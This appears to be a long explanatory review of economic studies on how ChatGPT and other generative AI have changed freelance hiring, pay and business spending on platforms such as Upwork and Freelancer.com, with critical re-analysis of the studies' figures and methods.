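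A commodity such as wheat sells for about the same price whoever grew it. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, use the word for technical change that makes the result of a job depend less on who does it. Coffee made by hand depends on the barista, but coffee from an automatic machine is much the same whoever presses the button. In their model, the output of a job is

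*A* = *z*^*s* × *ω*^(1 − *s*)

where *z* is the quality of the employer's technology, *ω* is the quality of the worker, and *s* is the share of tasks that the technology has standardized. If *s* is 0, a worker who is twice as good produces twice as much. At 0.5 the better worker produces 41% more, at 0.8 only 15% more, and at 1 no more at all.

This differs from automation because people still do every task. Pay can still fall, since an employer who can easily replace a worker has less reason to pay well. Fukui and colleagues had in mind businesses such as fast-food chains and warehouses, where an employer has a lasting job to refill, so their wage predictions don't directly apply to one-off freelance contracts. Siddiq and Zhang borrow the simpler idea that if an average translator with ChatGPT can nearly match an excellent one, clients have less reason to look for an excellent one and more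 reason to compare prices.

### From profile text to predicted contracts

Siddiq and Zhang collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026, 201,857 in all. They kept the freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a field of work, and divided each profile into four parts:

- **Self-description:** title, written description, skill tags and country.
- **Credentials:** education, employment history and portfolio.
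- **Reputation:** earlier Upwork contracts, client feedback, ratings and badges.
- **Price:** the posted hourly rate.

Self-description, credentials and reputation make up the human capital signals. They are mostly text, which a regression can't use directly, so a small language model converts each part into 384 numbers, much as Teutloff and colleagues did with skill tags. This way, the researchers don't have to decide in advance which degrees or skills matter, but the individual numbers can't be interpreted on their own.

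For each quarter, a separate regression uses these numbers, the price and simpler measures such as the average rating to predict how many contracts each freelancer gets. Freelancers had no new contract in 52% of quarters, so the regression predicts the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. Each prediction comes from a model fitted to other freelancers, so a freelancer's own contracts don't affect it. The predictions typically account for about a third of the variation between freelancers.

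### Dividing the prediction with Shapley values

The next step is to work out how much each part of the profile contributes to a prediction. This is difficult because the parts overlap. A translator with a good degree often has good ratings too, so the apparent value of the degree depends on whether the model already includes the ratings. Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added to the model.

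Here is an invented translator with two signals, on a site where the average freelancer gets two contracts a quarter:

| Information in the model | Predicted contracts |
|---|---|
| Neither signal | 2.0 |
| Credentials only | 3.0 |
| Reputation only | 4.0 |
| Both | 4.4 |

If credentials enter first, they add 1.0 contract and reputation then adds 1.4. If reputation enters first, it adds 2.0 and credentials then add only 0.4. Each signal's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.7 for credentials and 1.7 for reputation. The two values add up to 2.4, the difference between this translator's prediction and the site average. Reputation would have a negative value for a translator with poor ratings, because the ratings would lower the prediction.

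The four parts can be ordered in 24 ways, and the calculation requires 16 models per quarter, one for each combination of parts. Siddiq and Zhang then apply difference-in-differences to the average Shapley value of each part.

Their measure of exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks rated E1 by Eloundou and colleagues, meaning that a chatbot alone could halve the time they take. They compare translation, the most exposed work, with work that scores zero, such as audio production. The average freelancer in the sample has about a third of translation's score, so the estimates imply an effect about a third as large.

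### What the 7.8% measures

| Most exposed work relative to unexposed work | Since ChatGPT's launch | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-description | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

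The fall in contracts is probably larger than 7%. Like the study by Hui and colleagues, this one uses a logarithm adjusted for zeros, which understates percentage changes when many freelancers have no work. If exposed freelancers had quarters without contracts about as often as other freelancers, each exposed freelancer's contracts would have to fall by roughly 15% to 20% to produce this estimate.

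The figure for human capital signals means that the contents of translators' profiles now lower their predicted contracts by 7.8%, compared with the change for unexposed freelancers. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary from the university where the study was done, describes the signals as 7.8% less important in predicting who got hired, but the figure is not a share of the signals' influence.

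That could happen even if clients chose between translators exactly as before. Suppose a site has only translators and audio editors. In both fields, freelancers with strong profiles get three contracts a quarter and those with weak profiles get one, for an average of two. Every translator then loses a tenth of their contracts to ChatGPT. Translators with strong profiles now get 2.7 contracts, still three times as many as the 0.9 that those with weak profiles get.

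The average translator now gets 1.8 contracts, the average editor still gets 2.0, and the site average is 1.9. Because translators can be identified from their profile text, the model attributes the difference to the text. The average contribution of the profile text falls from 0 to −0.1 for translators and rises from 0 to +0.1 for editors. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.2, which is just the fall in demand for translation.

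Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the four contributions together had to fall by about as much as contracts did, because Shapley values add up to the prediction. The four changes add up to −0.071 log points, and contracts fell by 0.073 log points. Siddiq and Zhang put more emphasis on price's contribution, which rose despite the general decline.

The rise could have another explanation. The main model estimates a single site-wide effect of price for each quarter. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates got more contracts, but this advantage later shrank across all fields combined. If translators and writers charge less than average, a site-wide shift toward cheaper freelancers would raise price's average contribution in exposed work, even if translation clients had become no more sensitive to price than others. Other prediction models and another way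 of converting the text gave similar results, but they all average the contributions the same way, so they don't rule this out.

### Strong profiles and cheaper freelancers

A second analysis addresses the question more directly because it compares freelancers with one another. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample in half by how much freelancers' human capital signals had contributed to their predicted contracts before ChatGPT. They then tested whether the stronger half's lead narrowed more in exposed work than in unexposed work. They repeated the test with freelancers split at the median hourly rate.

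| Extra change in the most exposed work | Since ChatGPT's launch | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheaper ones | −3.2% | −7.9% |

All of these except the −3.2% are statistically significant by the usual test. The percentages apply to the ratio between the two halves, so a 6.2% drop reduces a lead of 3 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1.

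Cheaper freelancers may simply have lost less work than expensive ones. UCLA Anderson Review reports a 7.9% increase in contracts won by less expensive workers, but that figure is only the difference between the two groups. In the last four quarters, contracts in the most exposed work were down 9.6%. If those freelancers were split evenly between the two price groups, a 7.9% gap would mean that contracts fell about 13% for the expensive half and 6% for the cheaper half, relative to unexposed work.

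The two comparisons are nearly independent because strong profiles and high rates are barely correlated (0.07). Siddiq and Zhang use the price comparison to rule out the possibility that price became more important because clients who no longer trusted profiles took a high rate as a sign of quality. In that case, work should have shifted toward expensive freelancers, but it shifted toward cheaper ones.

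The result for strong profiles has the same problem of scale as Hui and colleagues' comparison of top writers, because an equal percentage loss looks larger for people with more work. Equal percentage losses would explain all of the narrowing of the gap between strong and weak profiles since ChatGPT if they lowered the adjusted logarithm about two and a half times as much for strong profiles as for weak ones. That is plausible because many freelancers have quarters with no work.

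The price comparison is less vulnerable because expensive and cheaper freelancers started with fairly similar amounts of work. Equal losses in both groups could explain only part of the shift toward cheaper freelancers in the last four quarters.

The ordinary margins of error may also be too narrow. They treat freelancers as independent, although the exposure scores differ only between 102 fields. Siddiq and Zhang therefore shuffled the scores among the fields 2,000 times and repeated the analysis:

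| How often random scores gave a result at least as large | Since ChatGPT's launch | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of strong profiles | 35% | 17% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers | 41% | 12% |
| Both leads shrinking this much | 4.4% | 0.5% |

By this stricter test, neither result is convincing on its own, even in the last year, but the two together are much harder to attribute to chance. They fit commoditization, but support for that theory depends on both results, and the one about strong profiles may be partly due to the scale.

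### What a 2026 snapshot leaves out

Siddiq and Zhang had profiles only from March 2026, which they used to predict contracts from as early as 2021. They argue that education and past employment rarely change, and they rebuilt each freelancer's reputation for every quarter from earlier contracts and feedback. Rates posted in 2026 were also closely correlated (0.85) with what the same people had earned per hour before ChatGPT, though this comparison covers only hourly contracts, which are 39% of the total. Prices differed far more between freelancers than over time for the same person.

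If some freelancers did change their rates, using 2026 prices would probably understate any shift toward cheaper freelancers. People who lose work tend to cut their prices, and people in demand tend to raise them, so some struggling freelancers would be counted in the cheaper half and some successful ones in the expensive half.

The lack of data on closed accounts is a more serious gap. The authors say their results apply only to people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. Suppose weak translators who lost all their clients closed their accounts, while strong ones stayed and took less work. The remaining weak translators would be the ones who had coped best, and the lead of strong profiles would seem to have shrunk more than it really did. The sample also excludes anyone who joined after 2022, so it can't show whether clients hired beginners who used ChatGPT.

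Profile strength partly reflects past success, because the reputation measure includes the number of previous jobs. Its correlation with contracts before ChatGPT is 0.71. Siddiq and Zhang accept that they are therefore close to testing whether freelancers in high demand lost their lead, but argue that their test isolates the demand linked to the information in profiles. Their model subtracts the change in the lead of strong profiles in unexposed work, so regression to the mean would matter only if luck played a larger part in exposed fields.

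The exposure scores are the main obstacle to applying these results to experienced freelancers in general. They do not separate substitutable from complementary skills, and some of the matches to occupations are odd. Full-stack development, which covers the visible part of a website and the software behind it, scores 0.05, and graphic design scores zero. The "unexposed" end of the scale therefore includes designers whose clients could use image models and programmers who could use ChatGPT. Translation scores 0.80 and most kinds of writing 0.62, so the estimates depend heavily on two substitutable skills and provide little evidence on whether a strong profile still benefits a programmer.

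Siddiq and Zhang also can't tell whether individual clients changed their minds or different clients now do the hiring. If AI mainly took over simple jobs, the remaining work should favor strong profiles, which would hide some commoditization. If clients who cared most about quality left the site, strong profiles would lose some of their advantage even if no client's judgment changed.

### Tailored cover letters lose their value

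Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the short letters that freelancers sent with their bids for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Clients could not see how much time a freelancer spent on an application, but before ChatGPT, a letter that responded to the details of a job showed that its writer had taken the time to read the post. Freelancers who spent more time applying were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

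To measure this, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter on nine criteria, such as whether the writer understood the task and avoided stock phrases. Letters copied almost word for word from another application got no credit for tailoring. The average score was 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile, and letters written with it averaged 11.9 in 2024.

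Galdin and Silbert then compared applicants for the same job to see who got hired. They express the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in an applicant's letter or reputation as the price cut that would have helped the applicant equally.

| Advantage | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Better reputation score | $27.96 | $46.24 |

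The value of a tailored cover letter to clients fell by about 40%, while the value of reputation rose by about 65%. Clients' sensitivity to price hardly changed. Before ChatGPT, higher-scoring letters predicted five-star work, but in 2024 they no longer did. Among letters written with the site's own tool, those that took less time scored higher.

This before-and-after comparison has no unexposed jobs as a control group. Besides the arrival of AI-written letters, applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. A client with 63 applicants may look only at the top of the list, which the site orders mainly by reputation, so reputation could have become more valuable even if letters had remained informative.

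Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, reduce this problem by looking at the months around the tool's launch, from January to September 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids for jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a callback (a private message from the client) fell by 52%, with most of the decline in the first month. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if clients couldn't reliably tell which letters came from AI.

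Reputation's link to callbacks grew 22% stronger, but its link to job offers did not change significantly. Cui and colleagues suggest that a shift toward work histories could favor established freelancers over newcomers. They found no significant change in clients' sensitivity to price, and no change in average bids or wages.

These results conflict with Siddiq and Zhang's estimate that reputation became less important. Differences in the work studied may explain the conflict, since neither Freelancer.com study covers translation. The methods also differ. Galdin and Silbert compare people competing for the same job, so a fall in the number of jobs does not by itself lower their estimate of reputation's value, whereas Siddiq and Zhang's average Shapley values fall when a whole field loses work. For programming, the Freelancer.com results are therefore better evidence of how clients choose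 between applicants, but they end in July 2024, before the period in which Siddiq and Zhang found the clearest shift toward cheaper freelancers.

### Who would be hired without informative letters

The most widely quotable figures from Galdin and Silbert come from a simulation. They estimated a model of the market using only data from before ChatGPT, and then calculated what would happen if letters told clients nothing and everything else stayed the same:

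- Freelancers in the top fifth by ability are hired 19% less often.
- Freelancers in the bottom fifth are hired 14% more often.
- The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103.

In the model, able freelancers write better tailored letters because they find it easier. Without letters as a signal of ability, clients rely on price and on visible facts such as reputation and country. Able freelancers also tend to need more money to take a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they can't always compete by cutting their bids. Hiring falls most, by 24%, among freelancers in the top fifth for both ability and costs.

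Reputation gives little protection to programmers in the top fifth by ability, because visible facts about programmers explain only about 3% of the differences in ability in the model. That group can include newcomers and leave out programmers with long records, so the simulation doesn't show that experienced freelancers lose work.

"Ability" is also estimated from bids and the time people spent on applications, and nobody's code was tested directly. The simulation leaves out any help AI gives with the work itself, and it assumes that letters become worthless, although their measured value in 2024 was still $14.85.

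Actual winning bids in the coding data fell from an average of $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterward, almost the same percentage drop as in the simulation. But the number of applicants had more than doubled by then, which could also have pushed prices down. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, which suggests that the letter-writing tool had little effect on pay in its first five months.

### "I can do this with AI, too"

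None of these data include the conversations in which clients and freelancers negotiate a price. Hasan (2026) heard about some of these conversations while interviewing 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. A woman who does search engine optimization and social media marketing said clients sometimes offered less than her asking price and, when she asked why, told her, "I can do this with AI, too."

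A client's claim that AI could do the job lowers the price if the freelancer believes the client might walk away, even if the client never uses AI or is wrong about what it can do. Exposure scores miss this effect because they measure AI's capabilities rather than clients' beliefs about them.

Only three of the 30 participants described pressure on prices, and Hasan presents their accounts as examples of how it can happen, not as evidence of how often it does. Most participants were students, recruited through personal contacts and Facebook groups. The three also attributed the pressure only partly to AI. One man recalled an unwritten rule among freelancers he knew that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. He said people now charged $1 to $3, and he blamed first inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then design templates and AI.

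A web developer said other clients build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These clients still pay for expertise, but for a smaller part of the project.

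## The growth of AI-related freelance work

Clients now hire freelancers to build chatbots, label training data, make videos with AI tools, correct text written by a model and finish software that the client began with AI. Jobs like these were rare or unknown before ChatGPT. Posts for them have multiplied while the rest of the market shrank, and the projects have larger budgets. For comparable work, though, clients offer almost the same hourly rate whether or not the job involves AI.

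### A small beginning on Freelancer.com

Zhu and colleagues searched posts on Freelancer.com for the names of AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and for general terms such as "language model". Of the 959,591 posts between ChatGPT's launch and April 2024, 1.7% matched. The average was 29 a day, up from 15 a day in the eleven months before the launch. (The search found some early posts because clients were already using words on the list, such as "chatbot".)

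The researchers estimate that the launch raised the number of AI posts by 750 a day, which is impossible because there were only 29 a day. They applied difference-in-differences to raw counts instead of logarithms. AI posts rose by about 14 a day and all other posts fell by about 736. The estimate is the gap between these changes, so nearly all of it comes from the decline in other posts. The researchers also write that AI jobs "compensated for this decline", but 14 new posts a day replace only about 2% of the 736 lost.

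The AI posts had a median minimum budget 1.4 times that of other posts, and they drew more bids. The researchers found two main groups among the posts about ChatGPT. In 1,560 posts the client wanted ChatGPT built into software, and in 735 the client wanted someone to use it to produce articles, websites or social media posts. The content jobs were already more crowded and offered less money. They drew a median of 45 bids, against 23 for the software jobs, whose average minimum budgets were almost four times as high.

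Zhu and colleagues also report that freelancers who bid on AI jobs had much better reputations, with an average rating of 1.4 out of 5 compared with 0.25 for those who never did. Averages that low mean most people in both groups had no rating. The AI bidders had sent bids to about 490 clients each, and the others to about 10. Someone who bids that often will come across several AI jobs by chance, so the comparison is mostly between busy freelancers and occasional ones.

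### What counts as AI-related on Upwork

The most detailed evidence on later years comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, which three researchers at OpenAI and three at Upwork published in November 2026. They define a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. A GPT model labels each post based on its title, description, skill tags and category. This works better than a keyword search when a post describes AI work in unusual words, but the description of the method includes no accuracy rate.

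The model then sorts AI-related posts into eight types, including "Non-AI Work Supporting AI Companies or Projects". A post seeking a bookkeeper for an AI start-up could therefore count as AI-related even if the work neither uses nor requires AI. Translation posts that never mention ChatGPT don't count, even when the translator uses it for every job. The label is based on what clients ask for, which may differ from how freelancers do the work.

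Clients' language also changes with fashion. A shop that wanted an "automated reply system" in 2021 might ask for an "AI agent" in 2026, and the count of AI posts would rise even if the two jobs were much the same. Upwork's own labels change too. It added data entry and virtual assistance to its monthly list of the most wanted "AI-enabled skills" for December 2025. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported the growth of spending on "AI-related work", but a year later it instead reported $112 million of spending on "AI-skilled talent", which could include ordinary jobs done by people with AI skills.

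The same caution applies to the company's skill rankings. *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026) reports that American clients' spending on six skills with AI in their names grew by 109% in 2025, compared with 23% for other skills. The 23% seems to cover only the other skills on a list of the fastest growing, not the rest of the market. AI video generation and editing grew most, by 329%. A skill needed only $100,000 in annual earnings to qualify for the list, and one that grew by 329% to reach that level would have started at about $23,000. Some of the growth may also come from clients of video editors switching to the newer tag.

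### ChatGPT conversations next to Upwork posts

The first half of the joint report compares what people do with ChatGPT with what they hire freelancers to do. The researchers sampled conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts in every month from January 2025 to June 2026, aiming for about 100,000. An OpenAI model used up to five of the user's messages in each conversation to assign it to one of Upwork's 64 categories of work, or to none. The researchers then dropped schoolwork, conversations with no clear purpose and those that matched no category, which left 36,896 conversations.

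| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | −0.57 |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.4% | −0.10 |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | +0.11 |
| Graphic and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | −0.14 |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | +1.38 |
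| Mobile development | 0.2% | 7.8% | +2.27 |

People use ChatGPT heavily for writing and advice, while clients hire freelancers mostly for technical and visual work. The table's two columns measure different things, so they don't show which work AI has or hasn't taken over. The ChatGPT sample includes personal conversations, so a question about why a printer won't connect may count as tech support, even though the person asking would never have hired a freelancer. A conversation can take two minutes, while a job post can lead to months of work. The sample also covers only consumer accounts, which excludes company accounts and other firms' coding tools, where much professional programming with AI takes place. A low share of conversations about mobile apps is therefore poor evidence that clients can't build apps with AI.

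The researchers calculated an "AI intensity" for 63 categories by dividing each category's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. Of these, 43 fit the pattern expected if AI replaces freelancers, with a share of posts that fell where ChatGPT use was heavy or rose where it was light. Of the other 20, six gained share despite heavy use and 14 lost share despite light use.

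If ChatGPT use were unrelated to the changes, about half of the categories would fit the pattern, so 43 is more than chance would usually produce. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because it would have the opposite effect. A category with an unusually poor start to 2023 would seem to have high AI intensity and then tend to gain share.

The link doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the changes, and the researchers don't claim it does. Their baseline also comes after ChatGPT's launch, so the comparison misses the initial drop in writing posts. Even so, content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall over the next two years.

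### A larger share of fewer posts

That last comparison implies that the total number of Upwork posts was falling, although the researchers publish only shares. A category can gain share by shrinking more slowly than the others.

虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites third-party figures that show a 19.1% drop in total Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. If that is the change from a year earlier, mobile development posts increased by about 14% and content writing posts fell by about 44%. Video and animation posts would also have fallen, by about 6%, even though their share of all posts rose by 1.38 percentage points, the second-largest gain of any category.

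Web development lost the most share, 1.98 points, which nearly cancels mobile development's gain of 2.27 points. Clients may have wanted more apps and fewer websites, or they may have listed similar projects under a different category. Upwork described a similar shift between categories in 2025, when work built with "vibe coding" tools, which turn plain instructions into software, began to appear outside the traditional coding categories. Mobile development's gain is therefore weak evidence that programmers as a group found more work.

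### Rebundling, with an example

The joint report's title refers to changes in which tasks clients buy together. Suppose the bakery's owner wants a short video advertisement. Before generative AI, the owner might have hired one freelancer to shoot the footage, another to edit it and a third to add animated titles. Now the owner can post a single job for one person to generate the footage with AI, edit it and animate the titles. The report describes this combination of AI video, editing and motion graphics as typical.

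Specialists are usually better at their own part, but each extra freelancer means another post to write, another set of bids to compare and another handover. If AI makes one person good enough at all three tasks, the client may prefer to deal with one person.

Rebundling, in which a client combines several jobs into one, can make the market look worse or better than it is, depending on the measure. If a client who used to pay three freelancers $200 each now pays one $450, the number of posts falls by 67% and the average budget rises by 125%, while total spending falls by 25%.

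To measure rebundling, the researchers sorted the activities in Upwork posts into more than 400 standard tasks. AI-related posts included an average of 3.35 tasks, compared with 3.19 for other posts. The difference is only 5%, so few clients can be merging three jobs into one.

They found a larger difference in which tasks appear together. They called a pair of tasks uncommon if fewer than 200 posts had combined them before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts and 2.4% in other posts. This difference follows almost by definition, since AI-related posts will often pair an AI task with another task, and few clients wanted AI tasks before generative AI.

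The appendix allows a fairer comparison by dividing the pairs in AI-related posts into those with at least one AI task and those with none, using two definitions of an AI task. Under one definition, 2.2% of the pairs with no AI task were uncommon, and under the other, 3.4% were. Both figures are about the same as in posts unrelated to AI, though the figures weight posts slightly differently. Clients are mostly adding AI tasks to familiar work, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused clients to recombine traditional tasks.

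A regression compares AI-related posts with other posts in the same category and month that have a similar number of tasks. It excludes pairs of tasks that appeared together in fewer than 20 earlier posts, so entirely new combinations don't affect the result. Among posts with two or three tasks, the typical pair in an AI-related post was about 40% rarer in earlier posts than the typical pair in other posts, appearing in 0.6% of them, for example, instead of 1%. The difference was largest, about 60%, in creative work with generative AI. It was close to zero in what Upwork calls AI-augmented professional services, where experts use AI within an established field, so these experts seem to be selling much the same combinations of tasks as before.

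AI-related work also became more varied. The researchers measured this with an effective number of tasks, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each task's share of AI work. If one task makes up half of all AI work and two others a quarter each, the sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and the effective number is 2.7. On Upwork, the effective number rose from 14.6 in early 2023 to 21.2 in late 2025. Building chatbots and machine-learning models remained the largest group but fell from 21.8% to 17.8% of tasks, while the shares of video production, social media campaigns and marketing automation grew.

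### Bigger projects at nearly the same hourly rate

Fixed-price budgets were 70% higher on average in AI-related posts than in others, and 52% higher within the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only 9% higher, and about 1.5% higher within the same category and month. But freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days of the contract.

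Together these figures suggest that AI-related projects have larger budgets mainly because they involve more work. A freelancer who gets 41% more hours at about the same rate earns about 41% more from the contract, which is valuable to anyone short of work. The researchers suggest that cheaper experimentation leads clients to try more versions and ask for more polish. A simpler explanation is that the jobs were different to begin with. Within web development, a post that mentions AI may be for a customer service assistant connected to the client's order system, while an ordinary post may be for a new contact page. Even in the same category and month, the assistant would cost more to build.

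The near-zero gap in hourly rates seems to contradict a figure that Upwork has promoted widely. Its *Future Workforce Index 2026* reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't, down from over 40% the previous year (Upwork, 2026).

A simple comparison like this can show a premium even if AI work pays nobody extra. Suppose a site has 100 programmers who earn $60 an hour and 100 writers who earn $30, whether or not the job involves AI. If 60 of the programmers and 20 of the writers take AI jobs, the AI group averages $52.50 an hour and the rest average $40. The 31% premium exists only because programmers take more of the AI jobs.

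Differences between fields can't be the whole explanation on Upwork, because the gap in posted rates was only 9% even before adjustment. The two publications measure pay differently. The 34% gap is in what freelancers earned, while the 9% gap is in the middle of the range a client offered before choosing anyone. If the freelancers who win AI jobs already charged more than others in their field, the gap in earnings will be larger than the gap in posted rates.

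Kelly Monahan, who then ran the Upwork Research Institute, described that kind of selection in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*. She said the gains in AI earnings typically went to people with previous experience in the field, such as machine-learning experts who added generative AI to their work. AI may well have raised their earnings, but they were probably well paid before it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to track the same freelancers' rates before and after their first AI job and compare them with the rates of similar freelancers who never took one.

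The premium could also have fallen from over 40% to 34% because AI work spread from machine learning into lower-paid fields like social media and design. That shift lowers the average pay for AI jobs, and therefore the premium, even if no one's rate changes.

Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates well-paid work for freelancers. OpenAI sells the technology, while Upwork earns fees on what clients spend and has made its marketplace available inside ChatGPT. Outside researchers can't check the results because the data are private. OpenAI announced the joint report in *Work at the Frontier*, and the summary at the top highlights larger budgets and more hours but leaves out the hourly rates. The full report includes them, and the 1.5% figure is more believable because neither company had any reason to promote it.

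### Which AI work lost value

Upwork's index also divides AI work by type. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. The lower average could be another composition effect, with new contracts paying less than the old ones. For example, if 100 old contracts still paid $500 each and 90 new ones paid about $363 on average, the overall average would fall by 13%, to about $435.

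The decline looks worse for the simplest tasks. HRD's *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*, an interview with Monahan's successor Jennifer Brett, reports that jobs such as drafting a social media post with AI grew in number while earnings from them fell by 28%. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. Fixing AI-generated work may be another growing but poorly paid type of job. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a Guardian report that such listings rose by 87% and that freelancers complain of low offers.

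The result for AI-augmented professional services matters most for experienced freelancers, but it is ambiguous. Upwork states that this work "grew 72% in volume with earnings rising 22%". If the 22% refers to earnings per contract, total earnings more than doubled, which would be strong evidence that clients pay more for experts who use AI. If it refers to total earnings, the average contract paid 29% less than the year before, which would be evidence against that.

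### Expertise in AI-related posts

Upwork's categories describe how complex the work is, and complex jobs don't always go to experienced freelancers. The joint report doesn't break down its results by experience, so there is little evidence on whether experienced freelancers get the complex jobs. In 2025, Upwork reported that clients still wanted experienced programmers for complex projects, and that freelancers whose jobs were at least a quarter coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. That is a modest rise over two and a half years, and Upwork doesn't mention adjusting for inflation.

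In the figures cited by 虎嗅网, nearly half of AI-related posts in IT and networking were for experts. Across all fields, entry-level posts fell from almost 15% of the total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. Their number then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for posts overall.

In another count of Upwork posts, Ovcharenko (2026), the founder of the data firm GigRadar, found the reverse. Expert-level posts fell by 19.1% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while entry-level posts fell by 10.9%. Fixed-price jobs worth more than $5,000 also fell faster than those under $100. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, since they may cover different periods and a single quarter can be unusual. But experts can't rely on AI-related posts alone to make up for lost work, because the total number of expert posts can fall even if half of AI-related posts ask for experts.

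## What businesses spend on freelancers

*Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens of Ramp, whose cards and payment software businesses use to pay suppliers, examines what clients buy instead when they stop hiring freelancers. Job posts and contracts don't show this, so Stevens used the accounts of thousands of businesses. The share of these businesses' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

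Stevens estimates that for every $1 the businesses most exposed to AI cut from freelancers, they spent an extra $0.03 on AI. This is not a reliable estimate of what it costs to replace a freelancer. The marketplaces' own accounts show a much later decline. Client spending on Upwork was still growing slightly in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later it had fallen by 10%, and spending on Fiverr had fallen by about 25%.

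### The buyers in Ramp's records

Ramp's records cover card payments and bank transfers from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens added up what each business paid to seven freelance sites, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to the two AI companies. The AI total leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, because Stevens could not reliably separate their AI products from the other things they sell.

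The study includes only businesses that paid a freelance site in both the first and second quarters of 2022. More than half of them paid no freelance site in the second quarter of 2025. But all of them were customers at the start, so the number of customers could only fall. If a fifth of customers stop in an ordinary year and none return, 49% will have stopped after three years. The study has no earlier group of customers to show how many would normally stop, and it leaves out businesses that started hiring freelancers after mid-2022.

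The freelance share can also fall because a business's other spending grows, so Stevens looked at the total paid to the freelance sites too. Growth in that total turned negative by the third quarter of 2024 and stayed negative. The total must have been growing at some point before then, so part of the drop in share probably came from growth in other spending.

Out of every $100 these businesses spent, the amount going to AI companies rose by $2.85, more than five times the 52-cent fall in the amount going to freelance sites. Most of the money for AI must have come from outside the freelance budget.

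### How $1 becomes three cents

To connect the two changes, Stevens assumed that businesses that relied heavily on freelance sites had the most to gain from AI. The study sorts businesses into four exposure groups by the share of their spending that went to these sites in the second quarter of 2022. It then uses a version of difference-in-differences:

share of spending = business baseline + quarter baseline + *d* × Exposure

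The coefficient *d* can differ in each quarter. It measures how much more the share changed in a highly exposed group than in the least exposed one. Stevens ran the regression once for the freelance share and once for the AI share, then divided the second result by the first. These are the results for the third quarter of 2025:

| Change relative to the least exposed businesses | Second-highest group | Highest group |
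|---|---|---|
| Freelance share of spending | −2 points | −15 points |
| AI share of spending | not given | +0.8 points |
| Extra AI spending per $1 less on freelancers | $0.30 | $0.03 |

The figures for the highest group are inconsistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives $0.05, not $0.03. If $0.03 of AI replaces $1 of freelance work, AI is 33 times cheaper, but the study's estimate is 20 to 25 times, which would mean $0.04 to $0.05. Rounding can't explain the difference, because any amount that rounds to $0.03 makes AI at least 28 times cheaper.

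The gap between the two groups' estimates is a bigger problem. In the second-highest group, AI is only about three times cheaper by the same calculation, and that estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two estimates, but that could mean anywhere from 3 to 33 times cheaper. The study's introduction mentions only the larger saving.

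### Who counts as most exposed

*Payrolls to Prompts* describes its exposure groups as quartiles of businesses, which normally means four groups of equal size. But it also describes the highest group as businesses that spent at least 75% of their money on freelance sites, and the next group as those that spent 50% to 75%.

The second description doesn't fit the results. More than half of all the buyers stopped using freelance sites. If half the businesses in the highest group had stopped, the group's average share would have fallen by at least 37 points, but it fell by 15. The next group's average would have fallen by at least 25 points, but it fell by 2. Unless heavy users hardly ever stopped, "75%" probably means the 75th percentile, and the highest group is the quarter of businesses with the largest freelance shares.

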